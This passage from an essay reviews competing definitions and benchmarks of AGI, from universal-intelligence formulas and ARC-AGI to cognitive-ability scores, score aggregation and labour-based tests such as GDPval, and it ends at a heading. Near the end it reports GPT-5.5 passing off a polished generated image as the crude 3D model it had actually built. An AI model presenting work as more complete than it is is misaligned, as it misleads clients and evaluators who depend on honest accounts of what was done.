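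Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. They describe an environment in which one first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other leads to the maximum reward forever. Suppose the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. An agent that takes the zero-reward action then scores at most 0.001, however clever it is otherwise, and every other agent scores at least 0.999. The zero-reward action can be whichever one AIXI, built for an ordinary reference machine, would take first, so even AIXI can score close to the minimum. They also proved that any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine.

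Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards what it does and punishes a rival for doing something else. This standard, which compares agents without weighting the environments, therefore never ranks one agent as more intelligent than another.

The natural reply is that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter had already conceded in 2007 that rankings could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Hutter and Jan Leike agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural, and a serious attempt by Markus Müller in 2010 failed. Requiring a short translation program to and from some standard machine leaves the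 same problem in choosing the standard.

Even if everyone agreed on the machine, one could still object to favouring simple environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula. A hospital ward, for example, would take an enormous program to describe, so a nurse's skill there adds almost nothing to the nurse's score. The weights don't reflect which abilities matter to anyone, though they may suit a theory of learning.

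### Skill-acquisition efficiency

An agent's universal intelligence score depends partly on how quickly it learns but does not account for how much it knew at the start, so an agent could score well because its programmers had already worked out the answers. Chollet designed his own definition around this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

He argues that developers can produce skill at any known task without creating intelligence. They can write the solution into the program, as IBM's engineers largely did with Deep Blue, or they can give the program huge amounts of practice. OpenAI trained a system on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. But it could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

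Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) summarises this as the speed at which a system acquires skills, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs to do so. Chollet also gives more credit when the new situations differ more from those the system has practised on. In simplified form:

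intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Suppose two people reach the same standard in Italian. One already spoke Spanish and took lessons for two years, while the other spoke only Mandarin and took lessons for one. The Mandarin speaker started with less relevant knowledge and needed less practice, so that person did better on Chollet's measure of intelligence. His formal definitions of these quantities use the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly.

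Chollet thinks intelligence only makes sense relative to a range of tasks, so he doesn't try to cover every environment. He considers preferring one range to another subjective. People, for example, are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. He proposes using the range of tasks that people can handle, which makes the definition depend on people again.

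*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but questions whether that is all people mean by the word. An elderly judge may be slow to learn new software and still give excellent advice on a difficult case. Chollet would call the advice a skill, which is a product of intelligence and not intelligence itself. This usage is consistent, but a court would have to assess the skill to find out whether AI could do the judge's work.

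### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the areas enclosed by green squares turn yellow. The puzzles rely on basic ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each has its own rule, and the organisers keep the final test puzzles secret. Chollet aimed to hold prior knowledge and practice roughly equal, so that a higher score would reflect more efficient learning.

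In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% on its puzzle test, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. The test only partly worked, because the score showed that o3 could solve new puzzles of this type but not how efficiently it had learned to do so.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the format but used harder puzzles, such as those with several interacting rules or a rule that depends on context. The foundation checked that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, and it reported each system's cost per puzzle.

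The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small interactive games that have no instructions. A system has to try actions to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning, and use what it has learned on later levels. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so a system that succeeds after hundreds of actions gets less credit than one that needs forty. This scoring is closer to Chollet's definition because the number of actions directly measures experience within the game.

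The test still doesn't measure what a system learned beforehand. It counts actions only from the start of the test, and a company may already have trained its model on thousands of similar games. Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The range of tasks is also narrow. None of the three versions tests whether a system can learn a language, a trade or how to get on with a new colleague, so a high score supports a claim about general intelligence only if learning the games predicts learning these other things.

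### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

How general a system is depends on how often each task comes up, as well as on which tasks are included. Suppose a system counts as general if it completes at least 95% of the tasks it gets, and one system completes 98% of office tasks but only 10% of household repairs. If 99% of its tasks are office tasks and the rest are repairs, it completes about 97% overall and counts as general, but if half are repairs, it completes only 54% and doesn't.

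*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI as a relation between a system, a set of tasks, the probability of each task, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. To count as AGI, the system must meet nine conditions. One is breadth, which requires it to succeed at most of the tasks it is likely to get. Others include learning new tasks within the budget, benefiting from earlier tasks, and judging its own chances of success accurately. Majumdar therefore concludes that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks and their probabilities.

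Majumdar's conclusion is hard to avoid if one accepts his premise that competence always means competence at some mix of tasks. But it is less damaging to AGI than it sounds, because researchers could survey what people do at work and at home, publish the resulting mix of tasks, and judge whether a system is general relative to that mix. Majumdar's proof that the verdict can change uses two distributions that each contain a single task, which nobody would choose as a test of generality. A system that did well on every reasonable mix could reasonably be called general. Majumdar also calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive a category error, but his argument applies only to forecasts that don't say which tasks they mean.

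Two of his stronger claims go beyond what he proves. One is that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop meeting the definition. But if the definition allows a 5% failure rate and the system fails 2% of the time, changing the mix by up to three percentage points cannot push it over the limit. His theorem assumes a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows.

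The other is that no computer program, including the system itself, could reliably certify that a system is AGI. Majumdar relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for all possible programs, whether they have a given property of behaviour. But the theorem covers programs that may run forever, while his definition limits the time and computing power a system may use. With a time limit and a finite list of tasks, a tester could in principle run the system on every task. Testers can also accept less than certainty. If a system completes 300 tasks drawn at random from the agreed mix without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%.

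### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) makes the more radical proposal of giving up on generality, arguing that even people aren't general. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and they seem general to themselves because they don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, yet it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. People call him good at chess only because they compare him with other people.

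Their other main premise is that resources are limited, so a system that spreads its effort over many unrelated tasks will do worse at each than one that concentrates on a few. They therefore think it highly unlikely that an AI asked both to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry would beat a specialist at either. They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to surpass people at any task people can do and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly systems learn new tasks.

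Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had already objected that the claim about people confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

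Goldfeder and colleagues reject several definitions of AGI as inconsistent because the definitions cover only what people can do. That objection works only if "general" has to mean "universal", and it usually doesn't. A general hospital, for example, treats a wide range of illnesses but still sends some patients elsewhere.

They also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that all learning methods do equally well on average when every possible problem is given equal weight. If every continuation of the binary sequence 1, 1, 1, 1 is equally likely, for example, no method can predict the next digit better than a coin toss. But a vast number of these possible problems have no pattern, and, as Chollet points out, the problems that arise in our universe are not like that. A method can therefore be good at most of what people care about, even though the theorem rules out one that is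 best at everything imaginable.

The argument from limited resources is better, since training a model on one task can make it worse at another. Yet Goldfeder and colleagues accept that one system can contain many specialised parts and send each task to the right one. A system that could both predict protein structures and fold laundry in this way would look general to a user.

Their replacement also has some of the faults they find in AGI. Requiring a system to learn to surpass people at any human task is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, and testers could check only a sample of those tasks. Learning speed is easier to measure than a complete list of abilities, but someone still has to specify what level the system must reach and how much it may know beforehand. A model already trained on chess manuals will learn chess faster than one that wasn't, a problem Chollet tried to solve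 by accounting for prior knowledge. Their proposal also doesn't specify how fast a system must learn to qualify, or which tasks outside human ability are useful. It mentions economic value and agreement in society as possible criteria for usefulness, but people might still disagree about which tasks qualify.

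## AGI defined by human cognitive abilities

Definitions that leave people out need something else to measure against, such as a reference machine or an agreed mix of tasks, and researchers disagree about those too. Many therefore still define AGI as AI at the human level. To make that precise, they have to decide:

- which people to compare the system with
- which tasks to include
- what score on a task is good enough
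- how to turn many scores into one verdict (the aggregation rule)
- what tools to allow, and how much time.

Each of these choices can change the result. Most adults can multiply two six-digit numbers in several minutes with pencil and paper. Very few can do it in their heads, and anyone with a calculator can do it in seconds. A model that takes one minute is therefore far above or far below human level, depending on what the people are allowed to use. Stating the conditions, as one would in an exam, is enough to solve this problem. A reader who commented on Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) raised the same problem and concluded instead that defining AGI by human ability seems arbitrary.

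### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. They reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew several principles from them. They would judge a system by what it can do, not how it works. The abilities they count exclude physical tasks but include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A system gets credit for an ability it has demonstrated, even if nobody has deployed it.

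Their grid rates a system on performance, which is how well it does tasks compared with people, and generality, which is whether it performs at that level on a narrow or wide range of tasks.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
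| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A revision in September 2025 renamed level 4, previously "Virtuoso", and still listed no general system above level 1. Morris and colleagues think level 2 best fits many earlier definitions of AGI, including Legg's, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to level 4.

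Morris and colleagues count only people who have the skill in question as "skilled adults", so they would compare a system's written English only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Todd defends this kind of comparison, arguing that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people picked at random. But the comparison group changes with every task, so to be "Competent" at professional work, a system would have to match a typical radiologist at reading scans, a typical translator at translating and a typical accountant at preparing accounts, which no single person can do. The bar also depends on who counts as skilled. A chess program of modest strength would beat half of all people who know the rules but lose to most tournament players.

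The grid doesn't specify which tasks to test or how many a system must pass. Morris and colleagues require a given level of performance on "most" cognitive tasks, and elsewhere expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, because people have gaps in their abilities too. Two testers with identical results could therefore assign different levels if one required a system to pass 60% of tasks and the other required 95%. Morris and colleagues call this an open research question. They suggest a benchmark that testers keep adding tasks to, since nobody could list everything a general system should be able to do.

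They would also settle the use of tools task by task. To find out whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would compare it with a person driving a car with modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. The user's skill also matters. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write prompts that produced its best results.

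In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed five levels of generality to go with the levels of performance. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that Morris and colleagues treat a system as either narrow or general. The criticism is fair, because a system that could do all office work but couldn't hold a conversation with a child would fit neither category well.

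### A score based on human mental tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". It specifies tasks in ten domains taken from CHC theory, a hierarchical model of human mental abilities used in psychology. Each domain contributes 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

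| Domain | One of the tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Evaluate an integral | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities under several constraints | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
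| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain has smaller parts with their own weights. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, finding the rule behind a pattern is worth 4% and planning is worth 1%. Mathematics, reasoning and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points that separate the two models.

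Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories. The tests measure whether a system can recall something after a delay, such as the plot of a film from last weekend or a grocery list from an earlier conversation. GPT-5 could use text in its context window, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that it had no appreciable ability to retain new information beyond that. They call this "amnesia" and consider it perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI.

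Developers can partly compensate for a model's weak memory by giving it a very long text to work from, such as all the code in a project, and they can connect a model that invents facts to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to cover for a weakness. They argue that long texts take a lot of computing power to process, can overload a model's attention, and don't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. They therefore don't count a model's ability to look something up as memory.

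The "well-educated adult" is an ideal, not the average of a real sample. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, rather than anyone with a degree. Many graduates have forgotten how to evaluate an integral, so they would presumably score below 100% and not meet the definition of general intelligence.

Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, which makes it harder for companies to raise a score by training on the published questions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders may therefore reach different totals, so their definition is less exact than a figure like 57% suggests.

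That figure is also out of date. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Earlier that year, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with a good harness would do better, especially on memory, but he doubted it would reach 100%.

### Comparisons with a real sample of people

Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests of progress towards AGI, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their framework, also from Google DeepMind, covers ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, including judging how likely one is to be right. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine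 several of the basic ones.

Testers would first give a system many tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions secret and having an outside party check the results. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they would work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues don't combine the ten percentages into a total.

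They write that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match the abilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the system may match far fewer than half the people on all ten at once. Suppose a system scores exactly at the median on everything, people's scores follow bell curves, and their scores on any two faculties correlate at 0.5, which is about the figure for ordinary mental tests. Then only one person in eleven is below the median on all ten faculties, so the other ten would beat the system on at least one. By the same calculation, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten, so most people would fail this standard themselves.

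Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and because users get the whole system. This is a problem when a tool does what the test is meant to measure. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search. Letting people search too makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory. Burnell and colleagues say that testers will have to decide such cases one at a time.

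They have not yet scored a real system, and the profiles in their paper are hypothetical. They say good tests are still scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### How to combine the scores

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on how its scores on different abilities are combined. Suppose a system scores 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 4 and 0 out of 10 on ten abilities. Its average is 77%, so someone who requires an average of 100% would say it is about three-quarters of the way to AGI. Someone who judges by the weakest ability would say it has not started, because its lowest score is 0. Someone who requires at least 7 on most abilities would say it is already AGI, because eight of its ten scores are that high.

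The rules can also disagree about which of two systems is better. Here is the same system beside one that scores 7 on everything:

| Rule | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 77% | 70% |
| Lowest score | 0 | 7 |
| Abilities at 7 or above | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The uneven system ranks higher by average score but lower under the other two rules. If the pass mark rises from 7 to 8, the uneven system passes on seven abilities and the even system on none.

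The best rule depends on how tasks use the abilities. If each task needs only one ability and all ten come up equally often, the average is a reasonable guide to how much a system can do. But many tasks need several abilities at once. For example, an assistant managing a three-month building project has to remember what the contractor promised in the first week, and strong mathematical ability won't make up for forgetting it.

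Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues for this reason that the average overstates progress. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable number, p:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more influence to the weakest scores. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for p from −1 to 1 into a combined score.

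| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's combined score | 7% | 24% |

His average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total Hendrycks and colleagues now give. The much lower figures are mostly due to GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory. If that score rose to 30%, the ordinary average would rise only from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

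Even the 16% depends on an arbitrary choice. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so GPT-5's should be 0%. Fourati avoids this by replacing zero with one millionth. Had he used one hundredth, which is still a very low score, the result would have been about 39%. He also points out that GPT-5 scores 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to his combined score than to the ordinary average. This is weak support, because the percentages come from different tests. An easier set of puzzles would have favoured the ordinary average.

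*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, with a separate threshold for each family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction. Only the system's worst result in each family counts. This prevents a strength from making up for a weakness, but one badly designed test could keep a system from ever qualifying.

The case of Henry Molaison shows why neither the average nor the lowest score is enough. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, but two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, which is above average. Judging him by his weakest ability would imply that he had no general intelligence, which seems wrong. But he depended on other people's care for the rest of his life, so an average would overstate what he could do alone.

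Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing a system's whole profile of scores along with its total, because a system with no long-term memory could score 90% overall and still be severely limited. A profile gives a user more information than a total, but a court or regulator that needs a yes or no would still have to choose a rule for turning the profile into one.

### Measuring jaggedness

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose measuring unevenness separately from overall ability. They take a model's score on each task, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. They cap very high and very low results, for example at 3 and −3, so that one extreme score doesn't dominate. The standard deviation of these results is the model's "jaggedness index". A model that is equally far above people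 on every task, or equally far below them, has an index of 0.

A worked example uses two tests. On a difficult mathematics contest with an average human score of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, or 1.99 standard deviations above the average. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, it scored 1.02 standard deviations below the human average. Its jaggedness index was therefore about 1.5. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tests, but much more on the puzzles, so its index was lower, at 0.91.

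The example only illustrates the method, since two tests are too few to describe a model. It also shows how much the index depends on the comparison group. The people who sat the mathematics contest were unusually good at mathematics. Compared with all adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have reached the cap of 3 in mathematics, and its index would have been about 2, making the same model look more jagged.

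A model can also be uneven within a single domain. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model may answer one question correctly and then confidently give a wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. It cites an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that seemed similar. A model that gets 90% of legal questions right may be of little use to a lawyer who can't tell which answers are wrong.

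### Objections to using human abilities

Critics can fairly call the equal weights in the CHC-based score arbitrary. Three of the ten domains concern memory, so memory accounts for 30% of the total only because of how Hendrycks and colleagues divided cognition into domains. They reply that some weighting is necessary, that they chose equal weights to favour breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable.

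For these two models, though, changing the weights affects the result far less than replacing the average with another rule. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted double, and 50% if the three memory domains did instead. No set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain.

A more serious problem is that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. A person with an excellent vocabulary is unlikely to be very bad at reasoning, so psychologists can learn a lot about someone from a few tests. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. Krakauer finds it surprising that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without referring to the psychologists' definition of it. Hendrycks and colleagues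 did take their list of abilities from psychology, but not the correlations that make a short list informative about people. Good scores on ten abilities are therefore weak evidence that a machine has an eleventh that nobody tested.

Todd suspects that even a score of 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities will be hard to turn into a benchmark. A LessWrong post, *a bad definition of agi*, argues that language models lack something most people have, which the definition doesn't identify. It compares them to a hairdresser who gives you exactly the haircut you asked for and then tells you it looks awful. Testers can't measure a quality that nobody has described, but such examples suggest that the list is incomplete, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that it is not exhaustive. Gary Marcus, one of those colleagues, used a different list of ten requirements when he argued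 about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026) pointed out.

Other critics could object that some human abilities don't matter to a machine. A system that controls a computer by writing code doesn't need to move a mouse quickly. The same could be true of memory, since people also rely on diaries and notebooks, and a manager who relies on a good diary is still organised. If a system can look up last month's decisions quickly and reliably, a low score for remembering them shouldn't count against a claim about what it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that current workarounds are expensive and break down over long periods. This is a good reply, but it depends on current technology, and a cheap and reliable workaround would make the low score much less important.

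Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. A system that can't plan, for example, would probably struggle with long projects. They admit that researchers still need to test these links between faculties and tasks. The 2026 paper on jaggedness acknowledges a similar gap in the evidence for cognitive tests in general, and warns that a list of human abilities may lead people to overlook important skills that only machines have.

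It also argues that a system with very strong abilities in a few areas could transform society long before its weakest abilities reach human level. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

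## AGI defined by work and economic effect

Some definitions of AGI are based on work rather than mental abilities, because a system's scores on ten abilities don't show how many people's work it could do. The best known, in OpenAI's 2018 charter, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People can apply this definition without a theory of intelligence, but they first have to decide what nearly every phrase in it means.

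### The wording of the charter

The charter doesn't specify how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may have, and supervision can cost far more than the AI does. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, used 220 tasks that each took a professional nearly seven hours and cost $361 on average. GPT-5 could do one for less than a dollar, but an expert needed almost two hours to check the result, at a cost of $86, and GPT-5's version beat the professional's only 39% of the time. If an expert checked every result and redid those that weren't better, using GPT-5 would cut the total cost by only about 15%, and using the older GPT-4o would raise it.

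"Outperform" could refer to quality, cost or both. Many companies would accept a slightly worse translation for a hundredth of the price. Todd combines quality and cost by asking whether you would prefer to hire the AI over a person for almost any job, excluding work that people value because a person does it. This reading is sensible, but it makes the answer depend on local wages. An AI bookkeeper that costs $5 an hour would save a company money in Zurich, but not in a city where bookkeepers earn $3 an hour.

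Whether an AI can do "most" work depends on how work is measured. In a hypothetical town, 60 people do manual or care work for $15 an hour and 40 do office work for $40 an hour, all working the same hours. An AI that outperforms every office worker and nobody else can do 40% of the hours worked, but those hours earn 64% of the wages. Counting tasks doesn't help much, because answering the phone could count as one task or twenty.

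The definition also depends on which year's work is counted. In 1800 about three-quarters of American workers farmed, so a machine that could do all farm work would have outperformed people at most economically valuable work. Farming now employs fewer than one American worker in fifty.

### When automated work loses its market value

AI can also change which work is valuable. Suppose the AI in the imaginary town does office work for a hundredth of the old price, and people buy as much of it as before. Office work then falls from 64% of the value of all work to less than 2%. At the new prices, most of the economically valuable work is manual and care work, which the AI can't do, so it no longer meets the definition.

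One solution is to fix the list of work and its prices in a particular year, much as statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) do this with 240 freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index*. They calculate how much cheaper the whole set becomes when clients use AI for the projects it can complete at lower cost, and call this fall "autoflation". However, a fixed list goes out of date as people move to new jobs. Mazeika and colleagues point out that electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the jobs those people took next. They expect that AI able to do all of today's remote work could also learn tomorrow's, provided developers haven't merely tuned it to the test. This is plausible, but a test of existing projects can't confirm it.

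SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT came out. In that work, freelancers' education, ratings and work history also became worse predictors of whom clients hired, while their hourly rates became better predictors.

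The total value of work doesn't always fall when its price does, though. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year while the average income from each fell 13%, which implies that total income rose by about 65%. The lower average might also reflect smaller projects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found that projects related to AI had larger budgets.

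### Jobs, remote workers and industrial revolutions

In 2005, Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which human-level AI would have to be able to do most of the tasks people do for pay. He would measure progress by the share of people's jobs that machines could do acceptably. The jobs on his lecture slides include convention planner, financial examiner, programmer and housekeeping cleaner, so the machine would need a body. Doing a job "acceptably" is a lower standard than the charter's "outperform", but doing a whole job is harder than doing some of the work in it. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes the employment test as more demanding than Goertzel's proposed test, in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree. This seems right, since many graduates couldn't do most of the jobs on Nilsson's slides.

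Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a "drop-in remote worker", which Todd explains as an AI that a company could hire for almost any remote job, including scientific research. This leaves out jobs such as roofing and nursing, but it requires the AI to fit into a company as a new employee would. A new accountant works within the company's existing procedures, asks colleagues where things are, remembers the answers and gradually needs less help. An AI that needs someone to prepare every task may be very useful, but it can't simply take over the accountant's job.

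Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, uses a weaker definition when he judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI. He asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He acknowledges that this excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

Holden Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" doesn't compare AI with workers. Todd defines it as AI capable of causing social and economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Such a system might be brilliant at scientific research but unable to do most other jobs. The term describes something people care about, but, as Todd says, it doesn't help predict which systems will be transformative. It is also hard to apply while the change is happening. The historian Arnold Toynbee popularised the term "industrial revolution" in English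 in the 1880s, roughly a century after the changes began. Profits are easier to measure, and OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once agreed to use $100 billion in profits as a test of AGI, but profits also depend on competitors and prices.

### Measuring AI on paid work

GDPval comes closest to directly testing the charter's definition. From each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of American GDP, Patwardhan and colleagues chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quotation for a medical equipment company. For each task, another expert in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or called it a tie.

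In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models. A version of GPT-5.2 that scored 71% won 50% of the comparisons and tied 21%, so whether it outperformed professionals at most of the tasks depends on how one counts ties. Even a perfect score wouldn't satisfy the charter's definition if "most" refers to wages, because workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, less than a third of all American wages.

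The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on whole freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues bought past work from freelancers, mostly on Upwork, along with the clients' instructions and files. The 240 projects include animated advertisements, architectural plans and product designs. Three people compare the AI's version of each project with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In October 2025 the best system, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, by mid-2026.

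Some of this increase came from better test conditions. The first systems had an hour for each project and lacked much of the relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise its work. But Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had a similar set-up and scored only 8.3% and 6.3%, so the model matters too.

APEX-Agents, a newer test by the company Mercor, covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Its tasks are shorter, but the AI has to find what it needs among duplicate files, half-finished projects and papers about other clients.

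| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects | 480 tasks from three professions |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare AI and human work | People compare AI and human work | An AI checks the work against a list |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

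Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the gap between 74% and 4% partly to instructions, which it describes as detailed in GDPval and incomplete in the Remote Labor Index. But Mazeika and colleagues checked that their instructions and files were sufficient to complete each project. The type of work probably matters more. GDPval mostly requires documents and spreadsheets, which language models handle well, while the freelance projects require a lot of video, sound and three-dimensional design. Two careful tests could therefore give very different estimates of how close AI is to doing "most economically valuable work".

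Checking the results can also be hard. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to show the project's three-dimensional model, but the model was crude and had no surface textures, which an evaluator had to open it to notice. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%.

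### Why success on tasks may not add up to a job

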